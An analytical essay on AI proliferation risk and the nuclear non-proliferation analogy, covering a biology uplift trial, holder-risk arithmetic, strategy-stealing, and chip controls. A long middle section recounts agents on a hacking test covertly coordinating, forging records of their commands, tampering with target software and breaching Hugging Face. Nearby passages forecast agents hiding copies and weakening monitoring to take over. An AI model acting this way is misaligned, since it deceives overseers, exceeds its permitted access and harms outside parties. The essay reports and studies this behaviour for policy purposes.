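Laboratory work is different, because a novice can follow good advice and still contaminate a sample. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, is the most informative test of whether AI helps novices with this work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

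The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, though that difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6. The trial therefore counts against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn beginners into competent virologists. It does not rule out a moderate improvement, which could matter a great deal if enough people tried.

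The participants used closed frontier models, but open models usually catch up within months, so anyone can probably now download a model about as good at general biology. The best closed models are now well beyond that level.

The lack of attacks is also weaker evidence in biology than in hacking. Criminals try to break into computers every day, so a tool that made them much more successful would probably show up in the statistics before long. Very few people have ever tried to cause mass deaths with a pathogen, so if AI doubled their chance of success, several years could easily pass before anybody noticed.

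## Would a few unaligned systems be enough for catastrophe?

How strict the controls need to be depends on how many people and organisations hold a dangerous system, and on the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe with it. If one person with a dangerous model could kill millions, keeping it from 99% of people might not be enough, but governments could tolerate a good deal of spread if defenders can usually contain a lone attacker.

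### The arithmetic of holders

Suppose each holder has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, whatever the others do. With *N* holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

If *p* is one in a million, this gives:

| Holders | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0009% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
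| 1 million | 63% |

If each holder of an unaligned system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each year, nine holders, the number of states with nuclear weapons, would go more than 100,000 years between catastrophes on average. A million holders would cause about one a year. Controls that kept the system from 99% of the million would cut the yearly risk to 1%, or about 10% over a decade.

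Nobody knows the true value of *p*, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If *p* is one in a billion, a million holders produce a yearly risk of only 0.1%. If it is one in a hundred, nine holders produce a yearly risk of about 9%. A *p* of one in a hundred is hard to believe for deliberate misuse by governments or large companies, but a developer could reach it without malice if its training methods tended to produce systems with unintended aims. Even a very small group of holders could therefore create too high a risk of loss of control.

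The formula also treats holders as independent, which they aren't, because many would run copies of the same model. Suppose a shared flaw had a one-in-a-million chance each year of making all million copies fail together. Each copy's risk would be unchanged, but the yearly risk of any catastrophe would fall from 63% to 0.0001%. If the flaw did take effect, though, a million failures would happen at once, and defenders who could handle one might be helpless against all of them. People also imitate each other, so a first successful attack could make a second more likely.

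Holders also differ in ability. If only a thousand of the million have the necessary skill, and each of those has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is still 63%. A government could then remove nearly all the risk by stopping those thousand people, if it could find them. It would be a common mistake to estimate *p* from the first few holders and apply it to everyone who comes later, because the first might be companies with thousands of chips and the millionth a hobbyist who never gets the software running.

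Defences also change over time. If better defences halved each holder's annual chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the million holders would cause two catastrophes on average over all future years, and the chance of at least one would level off at 86%. Most of that risk falls in the first year, so defences reduce it far more if they are in place before the system spreads. But if models improve faster than defences, *p* rises every year.

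### Bostrom's easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Almost anyone could then have caused a disaster, though very few people would have wanted to. In this alternative history, Leó Szilárd discovers in the 1930s that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

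Szilárd can't keep the secret for long. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he has to tell them why, which spreads the knowledge further. If the government bans nuclear physics, thousands of physicists will wonder what it is hiding, and some will work out the secret. After the first few cities are destroyed, governments might then be willing to confiscate glass and batteries, but people would already have hidden some. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with abandoned cities, constant police raids and no electricity.

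The argument relies on what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the small fraction of people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Their motives might be hatred, delusion, extortion or curiosity. A large enough population will include some of these people, and if everyone can make a bomb, hundreds of them will. Bostrom defines destroying civilisation as killing at least 15% of the world's population or more than halving its economic output for over a decade, which would take hundreds of bombers each destroying a city. The thought experiment is therefore about a few malicious people among a great many who can make a bomb. Bostrom says that if only a handful of people could make one, and only one in a million would ever attack, the situation would not be so alarming.

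That changes when a single attack can do much more damage. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. The first produces one small nuclear bomb, and most cities would probably survive in a world where such projects were possible. The second produces a pathogen that kills billions from a single release. One success would then be enough for catastrophe, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

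AI-assisted hacking looks more like the small bombs, because it involves many attacks that are each survivable. Help with making a pathogen could come closer to the second case, although the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial were far from achieving that. Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology exists, and notes that the danger ends if affordable protection arrives. Developers can fix software flaws, whereas a city has no good protection against a nuclear explosion. If protection isn't possible, Bostrom's main remedy is surveillance on a scale no country has today.

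### One attacker among a few holders

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, thinks a much smaller number of holders could be fatal. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) assumes that developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, and that it reliably follows its owners' orders. Herd expects AGI to be built to follow orders because the people in charge like power and obedience seems easier to build than good values.

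Herd doubts that the first owners of AGI would manage to use it to stop anyone else from building one. They would have to sabotage rival projects and then monitor the world to prevent new ones. They might not have the nerve to try, and the attempt might fail or lead to nuclear war. In Herd's scenario, more and more groups therefore acquire systems that can improve themselves, and eventually one owner tells a system to hide, build factories run by robots, grow more capable and take over.

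Herd describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma played once by a growing number of players. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if nobody attacked. Herd argues that the physical world favours the attacker, because an explosion is easier to set off than to stop. Nuclear-armed states are in a similar position and have survived so far, but Herd points out that there are only nine.

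One of Herd's readers objected that the argument contradicts itself. If whoever attacks first wins, the first owner could have stopped all the others quite easily. If stopping the others is hard, a later attacker would find it hard too. One reply was that an attack might succeed but be so bloody that the first owner puts it off, leaving it to somebody worse. That is possible, but the outcome would then depend on each owner's character rather than on the strategic situation they all face. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and didn't use them to stop the Soviet programme, but one government's restraint doesn't tell us much about fifty owners. After the discussion, Herd thought the world might survive a handful of unaligned systems held by a few governments, but not indefinitely.

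Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming an ambitious owner. According to Herd, Byrnes argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that a misaligned system could attack before anyone has secured the world's networks and institutions, most dangerously by triggering a full nuclear exchange. It would need no weapons of its own because it could use existing arsenals. Herd thinks this is less likely, mainly because he is confident that AGI will follow instructions. The attacker would also have to deceive or bypass the people who control nuclear launches, and nobody knows how hard that would be.

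### Whether defenders can keep up

All of these arguments depend on the offence-defence balance, a term from security studies for whether attacking or defending is easier. The Existential Risks Observatory's *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* sets out the usual argument that attacking is easier, because the attacker needs to find only one weak point while the defender has to protect them all. If a company has 100 weak points and protects each with 99% reliability, the chance that all of them hold is 37%.

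Defenders can improve those odds with several layers of protection. Three layers that each stop 90% of attacks let through one attack in a thousand, if they fail independently. But the Existential Risks Observatory warns that layers in one area don't help if an attacker can win in another. Excellent network security won't stop a pathogen. Defenders also have to obey the law, while a hostile AI could take over other people's servers and pay helpers with stolen money. But defenders also have public trust, legal access to money and staff, and help from the authorities. The group concludes that the balance is uncertain, which seems right, since it probably differs between fields. According to *You don't understand the offense defense balance*, people who work on biological security often say their field favours the attacker, but hope new technology could change this.

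Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the best-known argument that a few unaligned systems would not be enough. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people, helped by aligned AI, control the other 99%. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the unaligned AI. If every group can use its resources as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with about as much influence as the AI, and people should keep about 99% of the total.

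Christiano calls the premise the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-term influence, a similarly sized group of people could use a matching one. For example, if the AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned AI can make the same trades for a different bank account. Christiano admits there is no clean proof of the assumption, but he treats it as a reasonable starting point and lists eleven ways it might fail.

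He considers the first of these the most important. If people can build capable AI but can't align it, they have no aligned system to copy the strategy with. Asking another unaligned system for protection could make matters worse.

Several of the other exceptions come from human weakness. An AI may not need food and living ecosystems as people do, so it could threaten to release a plague, and its opponents could make no equivalent threat. Christiano's most extreme answer is to store people somewhere safe and revive them later, which he expects will almost certainly never be necessary. An AI could also manipulate the people whose wishes the aligned systems follow. These people could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, but many would be unwilling to live that way. Manipulation might also favour one side if simple ideologies are easier to spread than complicated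 values.

A minority can also gain from caring less about the outcome. In Christiano's example, it threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. Say the majority values keeping its 99% at 99 points, half the world at 50 and a destroyed world at zero. It does better by giving in if it thinks the minority is more than about 49.5% likely to carry out the threat. The majority can't make the same threat, because nobody would believe it was willing to destroy what it already has. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is. He worries less about reckless groups destroying the world by accident, because it seems much easier to cause extinction on purpose.

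The remaining exceptions have more to do with the long run. AI systems with explicit goals might cooperate more easily than people do, though Christiano thinks people coordinate well enough. An AI might also put everything into future influence, while people spend most of what they have on living. If people invested only a tenth, the AI's share could rise from 1% to about 10%, unless the majority taxed it. Values might drift over generations, or institutions might start pursuing their own goals. Another exception involves civilisations inside computer simulations. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also worries that "locust-like" values, which favour growth for its own sake, could outcompete good ones even after people have solved alignment.

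Even if none of these exceptions applied, the argument would not rule out a catastrophe. It concerns who ends up with influence, and people could keep 99% of it after a disaster that killed millions. It also works best for slow competition, in which the majority can see what the minority is doing and copy it. The majority would have no time to do that if a hidden group struck once with a weapon its victims didn't know about.

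In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives a more concrete reason to expect defenders to keep up. He was answering a scenario in which superhuman AI transforms the world within a few years and then wipes out humanity. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover the world with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, germ-killing lamps and air filters by the same date. This is a good objection to any story in which attackers get miraculous technology and defenders get none. But the filters would have to be in place before the attack, and building owners would have to agree to them and pay for them, while the attacker needs nobody's permission.

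### The swarm that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents at OpenAI took part in hacking Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest public account so far of unaligned AI systems working together.

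The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each received a program with a particular flaw and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The instructions ruled out any other method. But an estimated 30% to 40% of the test's programs can't be broken in the intended way, which left many agents with an impossible task.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. But they all installed software from the same store, and on 8 July one agent found that it could leave messages there by putting words in the names of new folders. Around 1,200 agents used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks, but after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scoring program to check how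 they had obtained the flag and to disqualify them. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check.

So hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive a checker that didn't exist. Some tried to replace the target software with an easier version. Others learned to run one command while the record of their work showed another. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained such a forgery, all on a small scale. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the rest.

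The agents turned to Hugging Face because it hosted data that might show how the scoring worked. On 10 July one of them found two working sets of login credentials for the site. The next morning it uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server release private files. By that afternoon another agent could run its own programs on Hugging Face's machines, and hundreds more agents joined in.

The attack faded early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but they don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

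OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent it. Agents had gained full control of the software store on 26 June and were already leaving each other messages there. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity the next day, but staff decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the messages, and then restarted its experiments. The agents were using a new message board within about a day.

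The incident is a strong warning against treating copies as independent. OpenAI thought it was running thousands of separate tests, yet a shared mistake about the scoring led hundreds of agents to attack the same target. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that judged the attack malicious and refused to take part, but at the attack's height over 90% of the agents active on the board were involved. The exact numbers may be off because the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of the evidence.

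The attack fell just short of loss of control, because it ended within days and did little damage. Keeping the weights secret would not have prevented it, because the agents ran on their maker's own computers. Better security might have, but according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the researchers who studied the incident say security alone won't prevent similar ones as agents improve.

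### What a more capable swarm might do

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was shaken by the findings. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) compares the attack with the cheating AI agents were known for six months earlier, and says it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra expects agents will probably be able to keep hidden copies of themselves running inside an AI company by about February 2027. These copies might then weaken the company's monitoring, recruit its newer models and gradually take control of its work. The agents in the July attack made little effort to hide from people because they were concentrating on the scoring program.

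Readers asked how agents running on a company's computers could gain power over everybody else, since robot armies and the like won't exist in six months. Cotra answers that governments and armies may by then rely on the company's systems, so whoever controls those systems could seize power. The six-month forecast covers only the first step. The later steps are much more speculative, and each would give people another chance to notice.

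Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable swarm of similarly misaligned agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months of September 2026. He thinks it could do so with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He uses this forecast to argue that companies should slow the improvement of their models.

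That would be far worse than any cyberattack so far. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, caused about $10 billion of damage, and Amodei's figure is at least 20 times as high. The internet also runs on many different kinds of software, so an attacker would need many working exploits. Epoch AI failed to break into Chrome with GLM-5.3, which suggests that some of these exploits would be hard to get, although better models now exist.

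A swarm would also need hardware to run on. The July agents used OpenAI's chips and stopped when something shut them down, and an ordinary hijacked laptop can't run a frontier model. Hijacked laptops could instead run simple malware directed by models on a few stolen or rented servers, but those servers would be obvious targets for defenders.

Amodei's company has an interest in persuading governments that AI is powerful and dangerous. BBC Science Focus' *We could be on the brink of total internet collapse* reports that when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the model only "incrementally better" than its recent predecessors and felt the public had been "played". Anthropic's later tests, in which Mythos Preview outdid Opus 4.6, suggest Marcus was too dismissive. Amodei's forecast can't be judged the same way yet, because its window doesn't open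 until March 2027. A takeover of the whole internet by then seems unlikely. An attack larger than NotPetya seems much more plausible, since it would take only a fraction of the ability Amodei describes.

### Why deterrence may not work

Nuclear-armed states have restrained each other partly by threatening to retaliate. Bostrom notes that strategists date the relative stability of the Cold War to the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, many of them on submarines. A government that struck first would have known who was going to hit back and roughly what it would lose.

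Investigators may never identify someone who attacks with a downloaded model, and a government that retaliated against the wrong country could start a war. The threat of prison still deters many ordinary criminals, especially those who have to collect a ransom and so leave a trail. It won't deter the people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who by definition would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

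An AI system has no cities that could be threatened with retaliation. People could threaten to switch it off, but that might not deter a system that doesn't value its own survival or has copies elsewhere. Some of the agents in July accepted an early end to their own runs so that others could learn from it. They did respond to the prospect of punishment. Expecting the scoring program to disqualify cheats, they learned to forge the evidence.

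Threats can still work on the people who own and host these systems. A government that feared a rival's AI project could threaten to sabotage it or bomb its data centres, and the rival's leaders would have to take that seriously. The same threat won't work on someone nobody has found who has eight chips in a basement. And if a system is acting without its owner's knowledge, the owner may no longer be able to stop it by the time they are threatened.

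## Where does the nuclear comparison hold, and where does it fail?

Threats don't deter an attacker nobody can find. To guard against nuclear attacks by such people, governments have kept plutonium and enriched uranium away from them. The fullest argument for doing the same with AI is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

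### The shared interest in keeping AI from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think superpowers can restrain each other through threats, including threats to sabotage each other's AI projects. Terrorist groups and small pariah states are less predictable, so the only safe course is to limit what they can do. Governments that distrust each other can still agree on this. The United States wants Russia to keep track of its nuclear material, because nobody gains if some goes missing. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure its uranium and chemical weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if the United States began treating advanced AI chips like fissile material, China might do so too.

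The argument from Hendrycks and colleagues is strong because it requires very little goodwill, but the history behind it is more mixed than they imply. Russia in the 1990s was poor and needed the help, so the Nunn–Lugar program is weak evidence about cooperation between equals. China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, and Khan's network later sold a copy to Libya. Still, the argument needs only the narrower claim that governments don't give terrorists nuclear weapons, and no government is known to have done so.

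How far governments share this interest also depends on the weapon. A pathogen could easily spread back to the country that let terrorists make it. But some governments tolerate hacking gangs that rob foreigners, and Ukraine linked the LAMEHUG malware to Russian military intelligence. Such a government might decide that capable hacking models in private hands hurt its rivals more than itself.

*The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) points out that the two countries can't yet agree on which AI risks are most serious. Singer, who works on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, still thinks they can cooperate without trust or consensus, because a model that helps terrorists is dangerous whether it comes from the United States or China.

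### Three measures borrowed from non-proliferation

Hendrycks and colleagues propose compute security, information security and AI security. Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and keeping them from smugglers, much as governments track enriched uranium.

Information security means protecting a model's weights and the research behind it. They want companies to be able to keep out well-funded terrorists and stop employees from leaking a model on principle, but they call security against a rival superpower "implausible". At most American AI companies, they write, a double-digit percentage of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and removing them would send that talent abroad. They worry more about publication than about Chinese spying, because published weights are "irreversibly proliferated". They would like an international agreement, inspired by the treaty that bans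 biological weapons, not to publish any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

AI security consists largely of model safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these with the checks DNA manufacturers run on orders for dangerous sequences. An AI company would verify its customers' identities so that a working virologist could get answers an anonymous account could not. Governments would test the safeguards themselves, partly because much of the relevant weapons knowledge is secret. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that licensing would suit AI, because good practice changes every year. They would instead presume a developer partly responsible if somebody used its model to cause great harm.

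All three measures fail if a single capable developer publishes its weights. The strategy would not stop China from having powerful models, so it depends on Chinese companies choosing not to release them. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about 17 months after the strategy came out. The proposed agreement might not have covered that model, whose known danger is hacking.

### Horowitz and Kahn's three objections

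Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have both worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, reject non-proliferation as a model for governing AI in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Their first objection is that AI is much more widely useful than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and nuclear technology matters to international politics mainly because of the bomb. AI is useful in almost every industry and isn't itself a weapon. They concede that AI might help someone build a weapon, but argue that a physics doctorate would too, and governments don't regulate doctorates like weapons.

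The comparison between AI models and physics doctorates is weak, because a university takes several years to train each physicist, whereas anyone can copy a model in minutes. Governments also sometimes restrict physics training. In 2016 the UN Security Council told countries to stop teaching North Koreans advanced physics and other subjects that could help their nuclear programme. A rule could also cover only models with a specific dangerous ability. That is plausible for virology, which developers can largely filter out of a model, but much harder for hacking.

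The objection is stronger when applied to the bargain behind the NPT. Countries that gave up the bomb could still have reactors, which run on fuel that is useless in a bomb without further enrichment. With AI, the useful product and the dangerous one are often the same file. A country could use a foreign model through a hosted service without holding the weights, much as many countries buy reactor fuel from abroad. But the supplier could cut off access at any time, and Iran cited the same risk with reactor fuel as a reason for wanting its own enrichment plants.

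Horowitz and Kahn also object that AI has no ingredient governments can withhold. They describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel", which works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. Chips are the nearest equivalent, but Horowitz and Kahn expect China to learn to make good ones, and expect better software to reduce the number anyone needs. They think export controls can delay the spread of the technology but can't stop it.

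The word "cartel" leaves out much of how the nuclear regime restrains governments. Most countries that could build a bomb hold back because of alliances, treaty commitments or a lack of interest, so an agreement between governments could survive without a perfect chokepoint. But nobody could have negotiated a treaty with terrorists like Aum Shinrikyo, and preventing nuclear terrorism has depended almost entirely on keeping material away from such groups. The objection is therefore most damaging on terrorism, where Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the comparison most. Their best answer is that outsiders can't get a closed model's weights either, as long as its developer guards them well. That answer holds only until someone publishes an equally good model, which has lately taken about half a year.

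Horowitz and Kahn argue that a country either has the bomb or doesn't, and that even a crude one transforms its position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually, as the value of engines and electricity did. They accept that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

Nuclear capability is partly a matter of degree. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades negotiating over numbers of warheads, and a country gains something from a stock of highly enriched uranium even if it never builds a bomb. AI could also have thresholds. A model that almost explains how to grow a virus may be of little use to novices, while a slightly better one might be enough for them to succeed. The 2025 laboratory trial found no such jump, but it tested only that year's models.

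Even so, the gradual growth of AI's abilities makes AI hard to regulate. The IAEA's threshold for a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium will be as useful in ten years as it is now, but the compute needed for a given AI ability falls about sixfold a year, so any limit governments set will need constant revision. But gradual growth also leaves more room to correct mistakes. One missed bomb could destroy a city tomorrow, while defenders often have months after a new model appears to fix the weaknesses it can exploit.

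Horowitz and Kahn would rather learn from bodies that manage widely available technology, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. These bodies are a better guide to regulating companies that sell AI. Their approach works because a drug maker needs approval to sell its product and an airline needs permission to land. Someone running a downloaded model at home needs no such permission, so this approach, like the nuclear one, does not reach them.

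### Differences that matter more for the spread of models

The table compares nuclear weapons with AI models on the properties that affect control.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Main builders | Governments | Private companies |
| Making another | Takes kilograms of rare material | Takes minutes and costs almost nothing |
| Measuring the danger | Inspectors can measure enrichment | Nobody has an agreed measure of alignment |
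| Giving it up | Inspectors can check the material that remains | Nobody can prove that no copy remains |
| Acting without orders | A bomb cannot choose a target | An AI agent can |

Governments built the first nuclear bombs, owned the fissile material and employed the scientists, whereas frontier AI models are built by private companies, which need customers and so have a reason to make their products widely available. An international treaty binds governments, so it would restrain these companies only if each government had first passed laws to control the companies in its own country. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from nuclear history, arguing that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

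AI models are easy to copy, so they spread easily and it is hard to verify that anyone has given them up. After South Africa gave up its bombs, inspectors could compare its remaining uranium with its production records. This was difficult, but uranium is a physical material that can be measured. If a company deleted a dangerous model under an agreement, inspectors could watch it wipe every disk in the building and still not know whether an employee had taken a copy home. A state that secretly kept a copy would therefore lose very little by agreeing to disarm.

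Alignment is harder to measure than uranium enrichment, even when inspectors have access to the model. Competent laboratories testing the same uranium sample will get nearly the same enrichment figure. Alignment is a disposition to behave well in situations that may not have come up yet, and a tester can only try some of them and observe what the model does. The model may also behave differently because it has detected the test. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face forged evidence for a checker that didn't exist.

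Hendrycks and colleagues, who otherwise favour the nuclear comparison, admit that this difference goes deeper. Bomb designers worked from a rigorous understanding of nuclear physics, whereas AI developers train a model for months and then examine it to find out what it can do, so these systems are "grown" more than designed. A government might therefore approve a model in good faith and only later learn about its most dangerous ability.

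The last row of the table matters most for loss of control. Non-proliferation is based on the assumption that the danger comes from whoever holds the weapon, so keeping weapons from the wrong people is enough. But the July agents belonged to a company that had no wish to attack anyone. Security for such a system would have to prevent escape as well as theft. A nuclear reactor is a closer comparison than a bomb because it can do enormous damage against its operator's wishes, but it can't try to get around its emergency shutdown, as an AI system might.

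### The criticism from nuclear specialists

Several nuclear weapons scholars objected to the comparison in the autumn of 2026. Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve (quoted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

Bomb secrets have leaked many times, but a leaked design still has to be built. Libya had Khan's centrifuge designs and failed to build a working plant. A person who downloads an open-weight model gets the finished product. Panda and LaRoche are right that nothing in nuclear history resembles this, and it is the biggest reason to doubt that non-proliferation could work for published models.

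Rebecca Gibbons thinks three parts of the comparison deserve more thought: command, safety and the Manhattan Project. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and millions could die within the hour. The head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model, though any deaths would come later, when other people misuse it. Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning about leaving such decisions to one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to launch first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

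A chief executive who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control of the model, and nobody else gains it, whereas a president who decides not to launch nuclear weapons keeps control of them and can decide again the next day. Requiring a second signature before publication would therefore be sensible. It would also be easier to defend than requiring one for every change to a hosted service, because the company could reverse those changes.

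On safety, AI developers again lack the settled physics that nuclear engineers can use. The Manhattan Project comparison is the most harmful of the three, because it encourages governments to speed up. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons wants the government to have time to deal with the dangers, and a race would take that time away. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject such a project. They think China would sabotage it rather than accept permanent American dominance or the risk that the Americans would lose control of what they had built.

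The Manhattan Project is a poor argument for racing, because its scientists feared a German bomb and Germany turned out to be nowhere near having one. Panda and McKeon (2026) warn in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the same could happen with AI, since governments tend to plan for the worst when they can't tell what a rival is capable of. Panda and McKeon see reliable verification as a way to avoid this, and as one of the few subjects on which nuclear experience is a good guide to AI.

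Some critics worry about how the comparison affects people's thinking. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, objects to equating AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. It suggests nuclear winter as a better image, and warns that the image of an attack invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The slow increase in hacking since 2025 fits that objection well, but a pathogen made with a model's help would not.

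### What an imperfect comparison can still teach

Hatz replies to such critics that most scholars use nuclear history for concepts, warnings, and evidence that governments have taken radical proposals seriously before, rather than to find a nuclear institution to copy.

One of Hatz's examples of a borrowed concept is a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race between companies. In the model, extra spending on safety can increase the danger, because developers respond by deploying immature systems sooner. The model is useful even to people who don't think AI is like a bomb. The main warning comes from the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. The 1946 proposal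 for international ownership of atomic plants also makes it easier to discuss radical ideas, such as an international monopoly on the largest AI computers.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history. Hatz counts even failed comparisons as useful, because they show which nuclear policies wouldn't work for AI. But the defence gives less support to a politician who calls for an "IAEA for AI" as if the design already existed. Hatz also notes that there has been only one nuclear age, so nobody can check which of its policies prevented a catastrophe and which only seemed to work because of luck.

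### Lessons for developers, states and personal models

For frontier developers, the most useful precedent is the regulation of nuclear power stations. These companies are few, well known and dependent on enormous data centres. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Altman has suggested an AI counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants. Such a regulator could require outside testing, protection against disloyal employees and prompt accident reports. It could not yet require the kind of risk estimate that is central to nuclear safety. A power station's operator can estimate the chance of a meltdown from the known failure rates of its pumps and valves, but no developer can similarly estimate the chance that its model has hidden aims.

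Agreements between states can borrow more from the politics of non-proliferation than from its inspections. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw that further spread would hurt them. They doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until those powers share some idea of what a stable situation would look like. The treaty's first rule, under which nuclear powers promise not to hand over their weapons, has a natural counterpart in a promise to stop companies from publishing models above an agreed level of danger. Other countries would probably resent a rule that the leading powers had written for themselves, as many resent the NPT.

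Panda and McKeon add that people often confuse two traditions of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian programmes stay civilian, while arms control treaties let rivals check each other's weapons. An AI agreement might need both, but a government could accept inspectors at its companies' data centres and still refuse them access to those run by its army.

Almost nothing in the nuclear system applies to personal models once their weights are public. That system deals with fewer than 200 governments, each of which has a capital, a seat at the United Nations and something to lose from sanctions. It has never had to manage a weapon that millions of people could keep at home. Its one relevant lesson is to control the source, which for AI means acting before the weights are published. After that, police and courts can still pursue someone who uses a model to commit a crime,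 but no inspectorate could find every copy.

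## Could chips be controlled as uranium is?

Governments may be able to control the hardware needed to train new AI models, even though nobody can recall a model once it is published. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of specialised chips, or more, for weeks or months. Officials can count chips and stop them at a border, which they can't do with a model file, so many proposals treat chips as AI's counterpart to enriched uranium.

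### How close the comparison is

Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. To print the finest circuits, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet light machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that this supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. The key companies are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The most advanced AI chips make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so governments could control them without restricting the chips used in phones or cars.

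Large data centres are hard to hide too. Belfield estimates that the biggest training run possible by 2030 would need about five gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people.

Uranium ends up in the bomb, while chips only help to make the model, so in that respect they are more like centrifuges. Chips that have trained one model can train another, and a developer that loses its chips keeps the weights. Chips also go out of date within a few years, whereas enriched uranium stays usable for centuries. Belfield sees this as an advantage for control, because a country can't stay at the frontier by stockpiling chips. But old chips still work well enough for someone who wants a fixed capability and doesn't mind getting it late.

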